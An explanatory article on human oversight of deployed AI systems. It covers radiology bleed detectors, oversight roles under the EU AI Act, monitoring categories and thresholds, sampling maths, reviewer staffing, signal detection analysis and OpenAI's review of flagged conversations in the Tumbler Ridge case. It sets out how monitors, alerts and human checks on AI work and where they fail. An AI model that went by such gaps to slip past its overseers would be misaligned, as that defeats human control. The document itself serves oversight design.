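# Human monitoring of deployed AI systems and the practical ability to refuse or stop them

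## What overseeing and refusing a deployed AI system involve

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system while it is in use and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and public agencies rely on it as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A person or an organisation may also want to refuse to use an AI system, or to be subject to one, but still need the scan, the job or the benefit that comes with it. Oversight and refusal both depend on practical things that a rule or a job title does not provide, such as time, information, working controls and another way to get the job done.

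*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case of a hospital that uses AI on head CT scans. The tool checks each scan for fresh bleeding inside the skull, highlights suspect regions, attaches a probability score and moves scans with suspected bleeds up the worklist. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, then reads the scan, accepts or ignores the tool's output, and signs the report. A missed bleed can delay surgery, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

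*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI bleeding detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration on 2,919 head scans. By the paper's counts, the detector was wrong on 592 of them, about a fifth. The share would be different in a working hospital because it depends on how many patients are bleeding. A "no bleed" output was right 98% of the time where 5% of patients are bleeding, and 93% of the time where 15% are. The hard cases were very small bleeds and things that look like blood on a scan, such as calcification or a tumour.

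### The roles and the actions

The company that builds the tool and sells it under its own name is the *provider*. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Both terms come from the AI Act. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a hospital that developed its own detector and put it into service under its own name would also be a provider. An *overseer* is a person the deployer assigns to watch the system and intervene. Gaube and colleagues insist that this person be assigned, because a doctor's presence in the room does not by itself create oversight.

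*Monitoring* means observing the system's behaviour and outputs against a standard, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. An *override* is a human decision to disregard, replace or reverse one output, as when the radiologist dismisses a flagged bleed after judging it to be a calcification. *Stopping* the system means halting it so that it ends in a safe state. Switching off the CT tool's flags is not enough, because a scan it had ranked low could sit unread at the bottom of the list. The *fallback* is whatever does the job while the AI is off, which here means radiologists reading every scan unaided, if the hospital has enough of them on shift. *Refusal* means choosing not to use the system or be subject to it while keeping access to the service or work it is used for.

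Overriding an AI system's decision and stopping the system are separate powers, and a hospital may give them to different people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, distinguishes between them in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Some of its controls concern anyone who works with an automated system, while others concern operators with authority to intervene, who should be able to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault.

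### Single outputs, the whole system, and the law

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, and their CT case spells out who sits in each.

| Layer | Who oversees | What they see | What they can change | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reporting radiologists | The scan, the tool's flags and confidence scores, earlier scans, clinical information | One case: ignore or override the output, stop displaying it, seek a second opinion, alert the surgical team | Continuously, while reporting |
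| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, patterns of misses and false alarms, clusters of overrides, incident reports | The deployment: restrict or suspend the tool, require retraining, change protocols and staff training | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event reports, negligence claims, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Permission to operate: order retraining, impose sanctions, withdraw certification | At periodic audits, and after serious incidents |

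Each layer of monitoring misses something. A radiologist reading one scan cannot tell that the tool has been missing more bleeds since the hospital bought a new scanner. The safety team can see that in the aggregate figures, but too late for the patients concerned. The layers therefore have to share information. If radiologists ignore wrong outputs without recording them, the monthly review has no overrides to count and the tool appears to be working well.

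The layers describe roles, and one person can hold two. The radiologist uses the tool to make a diagnosis and also oversees it. This is convenient for the hospital, but the two duties can conflict, for instance when checking the tool thoroughly slows reporting.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, instead reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or during use, and "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. By these definitions, the radiologist's override is control and the monthly audit is oversight. They conclude that preventing a failure always requires some form of control. A hospital whose only safeguard is a monthly audit may protect later patients, but it has no way to prevent a failure that harms a patient before the audit.

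Gaube and colleagues filled in this scheme as a worked example, along with others for hiring, air traffic control and insulin pumps. Writing down the roles is a good way to find gaps. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether a hospital organised this way catches more errors. Many hospitals may have nothing close to this arrangement, since Fang and colleagues describe AI tools in radiology as commonly unmonitored once deployed.

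### Three aims, in order of difficulty

What should all this watching achieve? Gaube and colleagues name three aims, each more demanding than the one before.

The least demanding form of oversight is *handover*, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, if a scan never reaches the AI server, or is blurred because the patient moved, the radiologist reads it alone. The radiologist must know that the tool has dropped out, but the tool may not signal this. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) lists among common false assumptions about oversight the belief that systems will pass unusual cases to a human. A system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody built in a way for it to defer.

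*Error detection* requires more of the overseer. The tool is running normally and has produced a confident answer, and the overseer has to notice that the answer is wrong and decide whether to override it. Success depends on how visible the error is, how skilled the overseer is, and whether a useful intervention exists. A radiologist can easily spot a large bleed that the tool missed, but a faint one is hard for the radiologist to see for much the same reason that it was hard for the tool to detect.

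The third aim, *synergy*, is that human and AI together do better than either would alone. This requires the radiologist to leave correct outputs in place as well as catch errors. A radiologist who overrode every flag would catch all the false alarms but also dismiss every correct flag. Synergy is the only aim under which harm done by the overseer counts, and people tend to assume it when they say that a human and a machine make a good team. Arranging for handover does not give a hospital grounds to claim synergy.

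### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) conclude that a person overseeing an AI system must have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to reduce risk.

*Causal power* means that the overseer's actions can change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to offer influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards the overseer's input by default. In the hospital, the radiologist might dismiss a false flag on the screen after the software has already sent the alert that starts treatment. A similar problem arose in 2020, when the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was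 applied.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would help. A radiologist who does not know that the tool does badly on scans taken after surgery lacks this access, and will trust a "no bleed" result on such a scan too much. Technical aids can help. Fang and colleagues ran five other models on each scan and measured confidence by how many agreed with the detector. On 138 scans, though, all five agreed with the detector when it was wrong, so agreement is evidence that a result is correct but does not guarantee it.

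By *self-control*, Sterz and colleagues mean that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. At the end of a night shift, a radiologist may know exactly which images need a second look but be unable to concentrate on them. The EDPS, in its own summary of the four conditions, lists "agency" instead and stresses freedom to override without fear of consequences from the employer. Lack of that freedom is a separate problem from exhaustion, and it calls for a promise of no reprisals rather than rest.

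The last condition, *fitting intentions*, is that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. If the department rewards fast turnaround and the tool supplies a pre-worded report, an alert, well-informed radiologist with full authority to change the text may still just sign it. The EDPS gives a real example in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare claims and issued debt notices from 2016 to 2019. Staff had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override it, but management set volume targets that largely determined their intentions, and many processed the notices without proper review.

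Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this account, a radiologist whose override does nothing is not responsible for the harm, regardless of hospital policy. Their analysis is conceptual, and they deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough in a given setting. An arrangement that meets all four conditions on paper could still miss many bleeds.

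### Automation bias and the leftover tasks

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Good performance encourages this bias because, as Sterz and colleagues explain, it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system is nearly always right. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Experience does not reliably prevent automation bias. In a mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites, radiologists at every level of experience became less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

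The difficulty of overseeing automated systems is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and flight decks where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the system and take over when something unusual happened. But skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when the plant fails, which is when the job calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. The human monitor "has been given an impossible task", Bainbridge writes, since if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should prevail when the two disagree.

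How far this argument applies to the CT case depends on how the hospital uses the tool. A radiologist who still reads every scan keeps practising and is not just watching a display that rarely changes. The argument applies more strongly if the hospital lets the tool clear apparently normal scans and sends radiologists only the doubtful ones. They would then see subtle bleeds and look-alikes without the regular supply of ordinary scans they learned to compare them with. Bainbridge also noticed that the first generation of human monitors relies on skills learned by doing the work manually, which later generations will not have. A hospital could therefore run such a scheme for years before the loss of skill became apparent.

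### Who may want to say no

Four kinds of people may want to refuse an AI system, and each needs something different.

A reviewer, such as the radiologist, may want to reject the output in a single case, which requires a working override and the time to use it. The organisation may want to remove the tool altogether, which requires a fallback, as well as a contract and computer systems that allow removal. The patient is subject to the system without having chosen it, and the radiologist can be too, because the logs that record how clinicians respond to the tool also record how they work. Consumers may also find an AI feature in a phone or a word processor. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, and Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the Act does not require private end-users to carry out oversight. A consumer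 usually has no safety team to call and depends on the settings the provider offers.

To use a formal right to refuse AI, a person must know the AI is there, be able to keep it out of their own case, and have an acceptable alternative. All three are in doubt for patients. In a survey at a single imaging centre, *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, most participants wanted the option to opt out, while AI use in healthcare facilities remained largely undisclosed. Susan Shelmerdine, a consultant radiologist in Britain's National Health Service, told TechRound that radiologists often never meet the patient, do not always know what the patient told the specialist, and "certainly cannot remove the AI interpretation from selected imaging tests". Under those conditions, the tool would process a patient's scan even if the patient had signed a refusal form.

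If the AI is removed from one patient's scan, someone still has to read it. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative. How much a hospital must spend to provide one is open to dispute. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, on language models in medicine, supports feasible accommodations but finds the patient's claim weaker where a hospital would have to maintain parallel staff or workflows. The concern about cost is fair, but many patients would need help in exactly those cases. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes the result as the deceptive appearance of choice, and argues that disadvantaged people are least able to absorb the consequences when an AI-guided decision goes wrong. Patients who can pay for a private reading elsewhere have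 an alternative that others lack.

The human alternative to an AI system can also disappear. One respondent to a pilot survey on professional ethics, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, asked what would happen to the right to reject AI if automated scan reporting became normal and humans were deskilled or no longer available to report by hand. Bainbridge's worry also applies to patients, because radiologists who can read scans unaided are both the hospital's fallback when the tool stops and the only alternative it can offer a patient who refuses it.

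## Deciding what to monitor and who should see it

People can override or stop a malfunctioning AI system only after someone notices the problem, and usually nobody will unless someone has decided in advance where to look. An organisation has to decide what the system records, which measures to compare with which thresholds, what triggers a human review, who receives the alert, and what that person may do next. It is easy to leave out the last decision. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report that practitioners were unclear about the plan after someone detected an anomaly.

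### From a log entry to an alert

For each head scan, the hospital's CT tool should record the case number, the time, the version of the AI model, the output and its confidence score. The record should also show what the radiologist did with the output and the reason for any override. For an AI agent, it would include every command the agent ran. Providers update their software, and without the version number nobody can tell whether a run of errors began with an update.

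These details are usually spread across several systems, since the scanner, the AI server, the worklist and the reporting software may each keep a separate log. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. The hospital can address this by making every program record the same case number and use the same clock, which is much easier to set up before launch than after an incident.

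The next step is to choose a measure and set a threshold for it. Suppose the hospital scans 400 heads a week and the tool normally flags 12% of them, or 48. The weekly count varies by chance, with a standard deviation (typical spread) of √(400 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 6.5. If the alarm goes off when the count is more than two standard deviations from 48, chance alone will trigger it about twice a year. With a threshold of three standard deviations, which allows 29 to 67 flags, a false alarm will occur about once in seven years.

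The wider band can also miss real failures. Suppose 40 of the 400 patients are bleeding, and a new scanner causes the tool to miss ten bleeds a week that it used to catch, a quarter of the total. The expected number of flags falls only from 48 to 38, and the alarm has about a one in twenty chance of going off in any given week. Adding up four weeks helps, because chance variation grows more slowly than the total. The normal four-week total is 192, the lower limit is about 153, and the failure brings the expected total down to 152. The alarm then goes off about half the time, but by that point the tool has missed an extra 40 bleeds. Counting flags takes little work, since nobody has to reread a scan, but it is not sensitive enough to be the only check on missed bleeds.

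The alert then has to reach someone who can act. One of the questions Rao and colleagues heard was "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The hospital might send the flag-count alert to the clinical safety lead on duty, who must reread 50 recent "no bleed" scans within one working day and may switch off the tool's reordering of the worklist without asking anyone. If the lead does not acknowledge the alert by evening, it goes to the head of radiology. If the AI server crashes, the reporting radiologists have to know within minutes, because they are now reading without the tool. Sending every alert to everyone would add to reviewers' workload and teach them to ignore alerts.

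### Six categories of monitoring

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, which sorts monitoring into six categories. The table applies these categories to the CT tool. The measures and recipients are examples, since NIST does not prescribe any.

| Category | NIST's question | A measure for the CT tool | Who should see it |
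|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of "no bleed" outputs that a second radiologist contradicts in a monthly sample | Clinical safety team |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Share of scans with no AI result after five minutes | IT support and the radiologists on shift |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Override rate, with reasons | Senior radiologist |
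| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to reach the AI server from unknown devices | Security team |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Number of scans outside the approved use, such as those of patients below the minimum age | Compliance officer |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Difference between patient groups in time from scan to treatment | Hospital board |

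The categories came from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from outside government, and the third had 157 members of a NIST consortium. (Rao and colleagues give a total of more than 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the remarks come from notes, and the organisers chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops. The publication is therefore a useful catalogue of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails or which method catches the most errors.

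Participants could not agree on who should do the monitoring or who is responsible for putting things right after an incident. They also worried about measuring the wrong thing. One concern was the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. Server uptime, for example, is far easier to collect than missed bleeds. Another concern was *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people are under pressure to hit a target for it. If managers praise a low override rate, for example, radiologists can lower it by no longer checking the tool's output, and the figure will be the same as if the tool had improved.

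### When the right answer comes late or never

An organisation has to know the right answers to calculate an error rate. In live use, these are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" (Dolin and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues). A hospital may learn that it missed a bleed when the patient returns, or it may never find out because another hospital treats the patient and doesn't report the miss.

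Lending is harder to monitor because a bank that uses AI to score loan applications learns only whether the people it accepted repay, and that takes months or years. If the system wrongly rejects reliable applicants from one district, the bank's repayment record can still look excellent.

Meanwhile, the bank can watch for *drift*, a change over time in the data a system receives or in how that data relates to the right answer. The bank can detect changes in the data before it knows who has repaid. It compares this month's applicants with those in its original test data by income, age or type of work, and investigates if they differ by more than a set amount. A change in the relationship is harder to detect. After a large local employer announces closures, for example, applicants may look the same on paper as last year's but be much less likely to repay.

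Early signs can narrow the gap. The bank can count missed first payments among accepted applicants. Among rejected applicants, it can count successful appeals and have an experienced loan officer reassess a sample without seeing the AI's score. The reassessment doesn't show whether an applicant would have repaid, and the officer may miss the same things as the system. To find out, the bank could lend to a small random selection of people just below the cut-off and see who repays. It would lose some money, and some of those borrowers would be left with debts they cannot pay.

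All these comparisons need a baseline, and participants in NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had established one. Organizations should establish the baseline before launch and include how well staff did the job without AI.

### What a clean sample of 300 proves

Some outputs have a right answer that a person can check immediately. Suppose the bank also uses AI to read income figures from applicants' documents, and a clerk compares 300 randomly chosen outputs with the originals and finds no errors. How accurate is the system?

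If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that 300 independent outputs contain no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is about 4.9% at an error rate of 1%, and smaller at higher rates. Since the bank found no errors in its sample of 300, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of outputs checked gives approximately this upper limit.

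Suppose that 5% of the documents are handwritten. A random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. If the clerk finds no errors among those 15, the upper limit on the error rate for handwritten documents is still 3 divided by 15, or 20% (the exact calculation gives 18%). Even if the system misread one handwritten document in ten, the clerk would have about a one in five chance of finding no errors among the 15. The system could look almost perfect overall while nearly all its errors affected applicants who submit handwritten documents, perhaps casual workers or people with very small employers.

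The remedy is to sample by risk, which here means reserving half of the checks for handwritten documents.

| Documents | Share of cases | Checked in a random sample | Upper limit on error rate if no errors found | Checked when half are reserved | Upper limit on error rate if no errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 95% | 285 | 1.0% | 150 | 2.0% |
| Handwritten | 5% | 15 | 18% | 150 | 2.0% |

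For the same amount of work, the bank gets a much more precise error rate for handwritten documents and a somewhat less precise one for typed documents. It must then weight the results when it estimates the overall error rate. If the clerk finds six errors among the 150 handwritten documents and none among the typed ones, the raw figure is 6 in 300, or 2%. But the handwritten documents, with an error rate of 4%, make up only 5% of all cases, so the overall estimate is 4% of 5%, or 0.2%.

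Other good candidates for extra checks are outputs with low confidence scores, decisions that would do serious harm if wrong, and everything in the first weeks after an update. Some of the sample should stay random, because the bank can only target risks it has already thought of. The limits in the table also assume that the clerk notices every error. If the clerk catches only half of them, finding no errors in 300 outputs supports a limit of about 2%, not 1%.

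### What the provider and the deployer can each see

The provider of the CT tool knows how it performed in testing, which version each hospital runs and what hospitals have complained about, but not what happened to the patients. Each hospital can find out what happened to its own patients, at least those who stay in its care, but it sees only its own cases. A fault that causes one missed bleed per hospital per year will look like bad luck at each of 50 hospitals, and only someone who receives reports from all 50 can recognise it as a fault.

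The provider and the hospital therefore each have to share information the other lacks. The provider should tell the hospital about every update before it takes effect, and share known weaknesses, test results for different scanners and patient groups, and faults that other customers have found. The hospital should report wrong outputs, overrides and the reasons for them, what later happened to the patients, and any change in how it uses the tool, such as a new scanner.

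Participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations have little incentive to report incidents and treat much of the relevant information as proprietary. Some did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Vendors also released features faster than customers could check them. Privacy law is also an obstacle, because activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent. A deployer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so that is the time to negotiate update notices, access to logs and a named contact for faults.

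The split is worse in two situations. Staff may put work questions to a chatbot through a personal account, which leaves the employer with no log. And if a deployer runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the provider may see nothing of how people use it and cannot recall it if it proves faulty, so the deployer has to do all the monitoring.

### How a chatbot provider's staff come to read conversations

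When a member of the public uses a chatbot directly, with no hospital or bank in between, the provider is the only organisation watching. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, which are models trained to sort content into categories, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. When they flag a conversation, trained staff read it along with the surrounding messages and look for patterns over time. Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. Users can appeal against a ban. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

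Humans review flagged conversations because, as OpenAI acknowledges, automated systems may not fully capture intent. This means strangers read private conversations, most of them probably harmless. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a real plan for violence, and a detector catches all of these but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Staff would then read about 1,000 innocent conversations for each real plan. Some would be from people writing thrillers or talking about the news, and others from people confiding something they had told nobody else.

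OpenAI limits what reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality. Its *Transparency & content moderation* says the company may notify users when it takes action against them, but does not mention notifying users whose conversations staff read without taking action.

Better detectors reduce how much of users' private content reviewers see. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), a new OpenAI classifier for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while catching the same number of abusive ones, which leaves reviewers about half as many to look at. Another approach is to study conversations in aggregate, as the AI company Anthropic does with its tool Clio. This protects privacy but gives up detail, and a summary of trends will not show a single dangerous conversation to someone who can act on it.

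### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the user's account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's policy and whether to refer the case to the police. The company banned the account but made no referral because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral. Detection and human review had both taken place, but OpenAI later judged its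 referral rule too narrow. It has since loosened the criteria to allow for users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date, and O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account today.

According to the letter, work on the new criteria began "several months" earlier, so it started before the shooting. O'Leary does not mention whether anyone reviewed old borderline cases. An organisation that changes a threshold should decide whether to review such cases, since the people it let through under the old threshold are still there.

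The ban also failed to keep the shooter out. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders missed, and the company found it only after the shooter's name became public. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) describes court filings that allege the shooter used the same device for both accounts.

It is disputed who decided not to call the police. British Columbia is suing OpenAI and alleges that the review team recommended a referral but the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Plaintiffs in other lawsuits blame OpenAI's global affairs team (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies those claims, and no court has ruled on them. If O’Leary's account is complete, a better threshold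 would have sent the case to the police. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers had already concluded that the case should go to the police, and the process lacked a rule about who decides and who may reverse the decision.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. NPR reports that the police already knew the shooter and had at one point removed guns from the home. A lower threshold also means the police will hear about more people who never intended any harm. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI published the number of referrals without a baseline. To judge the new rule, outsiders would also need to know how many conversations staff read, how many they dismissed, and in how many of the referrals the police found a real threat.

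## Calculating how much human reviewers can check and catch

A deployer can work out before launch how many reviewers it needs. It multiplies the number of cases per day by the minutes each case takes, then divides by the minutes per day that one reviewer can spend reviewing. Suppose a benefits agency's AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a proper check takes 3 minutes. Checking them all takes 500 hours a day. If each reviewer has 6 hours for reviewing after breaks, meetings and messages, the agency needs 84 people on duty every day. To cover holidays and sick leave, it has to employ about 100, assuming each person works 220 of the year's 260 weekdays.

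Suppose the agency hires 20 reviewers. Together they have 7,200 minutes a day, or 43 seconds for each of the 10,000 cases. If they spend 3 minutes on each case, they get through 2,400, and the other 7,600 go out unchecked.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the review time for each, and C is the reviewers' total available time. When there is more to review than time allows, reviewers either skip some outputs or check all of them less thoroughly, and in both cases they catch a smaller share of the errors. Naito's evidence comes from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. Promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

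The formula is only as accurate as its figure for minutes per case, which should come from timing experienced staff on real cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a US state that did this for food-benefit claims. Caseworkers needed just under 5 minutes to check a household's income and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. At 10,000 cases a day, the broader check would require about 70 more reviewers.

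Hiring may never catch up with the review load where outsiders can submit as much as they like, as with patent applications. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers covers 2.6 years of growth.

### What reviewers catch and what they spoil

Even a fully staffed team makes mistakes. Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to describe how people distinguish signal from noise, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for wrong AI outputs. The calculation needs three figures. The *error rate* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong before any review. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override.

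Suppose 1% of the agency's 10,000 outputs are wrong, and its 84 reviewers have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of the 100 wrong outputs, they fix 70 and miss 30. Of the 9,900 correct outputs, they override 495. Only 70 of their 565 overrides, about one in eight, are right. The day ends with 30 + 495 = 525 wrong results, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed the outputs.

These reviewers reach the right result in almost 95% of cases, which is respectable for most human work, but the system alone is right in 99%. The calculation assumes that overriding a wrong output always corrects it. A real reviewer may replace one wrong benefit amount with another, which would lower their accuracy slightly. The overrides also take time. If each needs ten minutes to write up, 565 of them add 94 hours of work a day, which would take 16 more reviewers.

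The reviewers could change these figures without getting any better at the job. Wrong outputs look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap, so a reviewer has to decide how much suspicion is enough for an override. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calls this threshold the *criterion* and separates it from *sensitivity*, which is how different flawed and sound work look to the reviewer. A lower threshold catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs.

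Sensitivity, written d′, equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For the agency's reviewers, d′ is 0.52 − (−1.65), or about 2.17. The table keeps sensitivity fixed and changes only the threshold. Its last column counts a wrong override as 1 and a missed error as 100.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Wrong overrides | Missed errors | Wrong results | Cost if a missed error counts 100 |
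|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 10 | 82 | 92 | 8,210 |
| 1% | 44% | 99 | 56 | 155 | 5,699 |
| 5% | 70% | 495 | 30 | 525 | 3,495 |
| 14% | 86% | 1,386 | 14 | 1,400 | 2,786 |
| 30% | 95% | 2,970 | 5 | 2,975 | 3,470 |

If a missed error and a wrong override matter equally, these reviewers do best by overriding almost nothing. Eighty-four people would then prevent eight wrong results a day. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a wrong override, they should override far more than they do now, even though nearly all their overrides will be wrong.

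Reviewers with the same accuracy score can have different thresholds for overriding an output, a problem that *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises about AI decision aids. On a test where half the outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors but overrides 30% of the correct outputs scores 80%, and so does one who catches 70% and overrides 10%. On the agency's real caseload, the first would override 2,970 correct decisions a day and the second 990.

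### The condition for review to help

The agency can check whether review is worth having with a short formula. Let *e* be the error rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. Let *M* be the cost of a missed error and *W* the cost of a wrong override. For each output, review saves *e* × *H* × *M* on average, because it catches that share of the errors. It loses (1 − *e*) × *F* × *W*, because it spoils that share of the correct outputs. Review helps if the saving is larger than the loss, and rearranging gives:

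*H* / *F* > ((1 − *e*) / *e*) × (*W* / *M*)

A reviewer's overrides reduce harm overall only if the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate exceeds the product of two ratios: correct outputs to wrong outputs, and the harm from a wrong override to the harm from a missed error.

In the example, the left side is 70/5, or 14. There are 99 correct outputs for every wrong one, so if a missed error and a wrong override are equally harmful, the right side is 99 and review does more harm than good. If a missed error is 100 times as harmful, the right side falls to 0.99 and review is easily worthwhile. Measured in units of one wrong override, total harm falls from 10,000 without review to 3,495 with it, although the number of wrong results still rises from 100 to 525. Review breaks even when a missed error is about seven times as harmful as a wrong override (99/14). A missed bleed in the brain clearly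 exceeds that ratio when a wrong override only means a second scan, but a letter sent to the wrong department probably does not.

This calculation leaves out reviewers' wages. The agency pays for 500 hours of review to catch 70 errors, or about seven hours per error. Missed errors and wrong overrides may also harm different people. For instance, a missed overpayment may cost the agency money, while a wrong override may cut off a family's food budget. Someone has to choose the ratio of *M* to *W*, and writing it down is better than leaving each reviewer to guess.

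An individual reviewer can use a related rule to decide when to override an output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people use AI, gives the best threshold as the same product of the two ratios, with the benefits of correct decisions added to the harms of mistakes. Without those benefits, if 1% of outputs are wrong and a missed error is as bad as a needless override, the reviewer should override only when what they see is at least 99 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a needless override, the reviewer should override even when what they see is equally likely to come from either.

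The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. At an error rate of 10%, there are only nine correct outputs for each wrong one, so the agency's reviewers would reduce the number of wrong results because their ratio of 14 is higher than 9. If overriding a correct output does as much harm as missing a wrong one, the reviewers stop being useful once the error rate drops below about 6.7%. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, and asks how often the doctors could tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question, the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, and they override it whenever they disagree. Their ratio is then 80/20, or 4, which is less than 9, and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Experiments with AI advice have often found this kind of loss.

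One remedy is to have a second reviewer check only the overrides. Suppose this reviewer rereads the agency's 565 overrides, confirms 90% of the right ones and reverses 90% of the wrong ones. The two reviews together then fix 63 of the system's 100 errors and spoil about 50 correct outputs, leaving 87 wrong results instead of 100. At ten minutes per override, the second check takes another 94 hours. It works this well only if the second reviewer judges independently instead of deferring to the first.

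### Why rare errors are harder to find

The calculations so far use a fixed hit rate, but people miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A deployer who tests its reviewers on cases of which half contain errors could therefore measure a hit rate of 93% and get 70% in daily use.

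*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of searches for rare and common targets. When targets were rare, searchers wanted much more evidence before reporting one, and their threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, hardly changed. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

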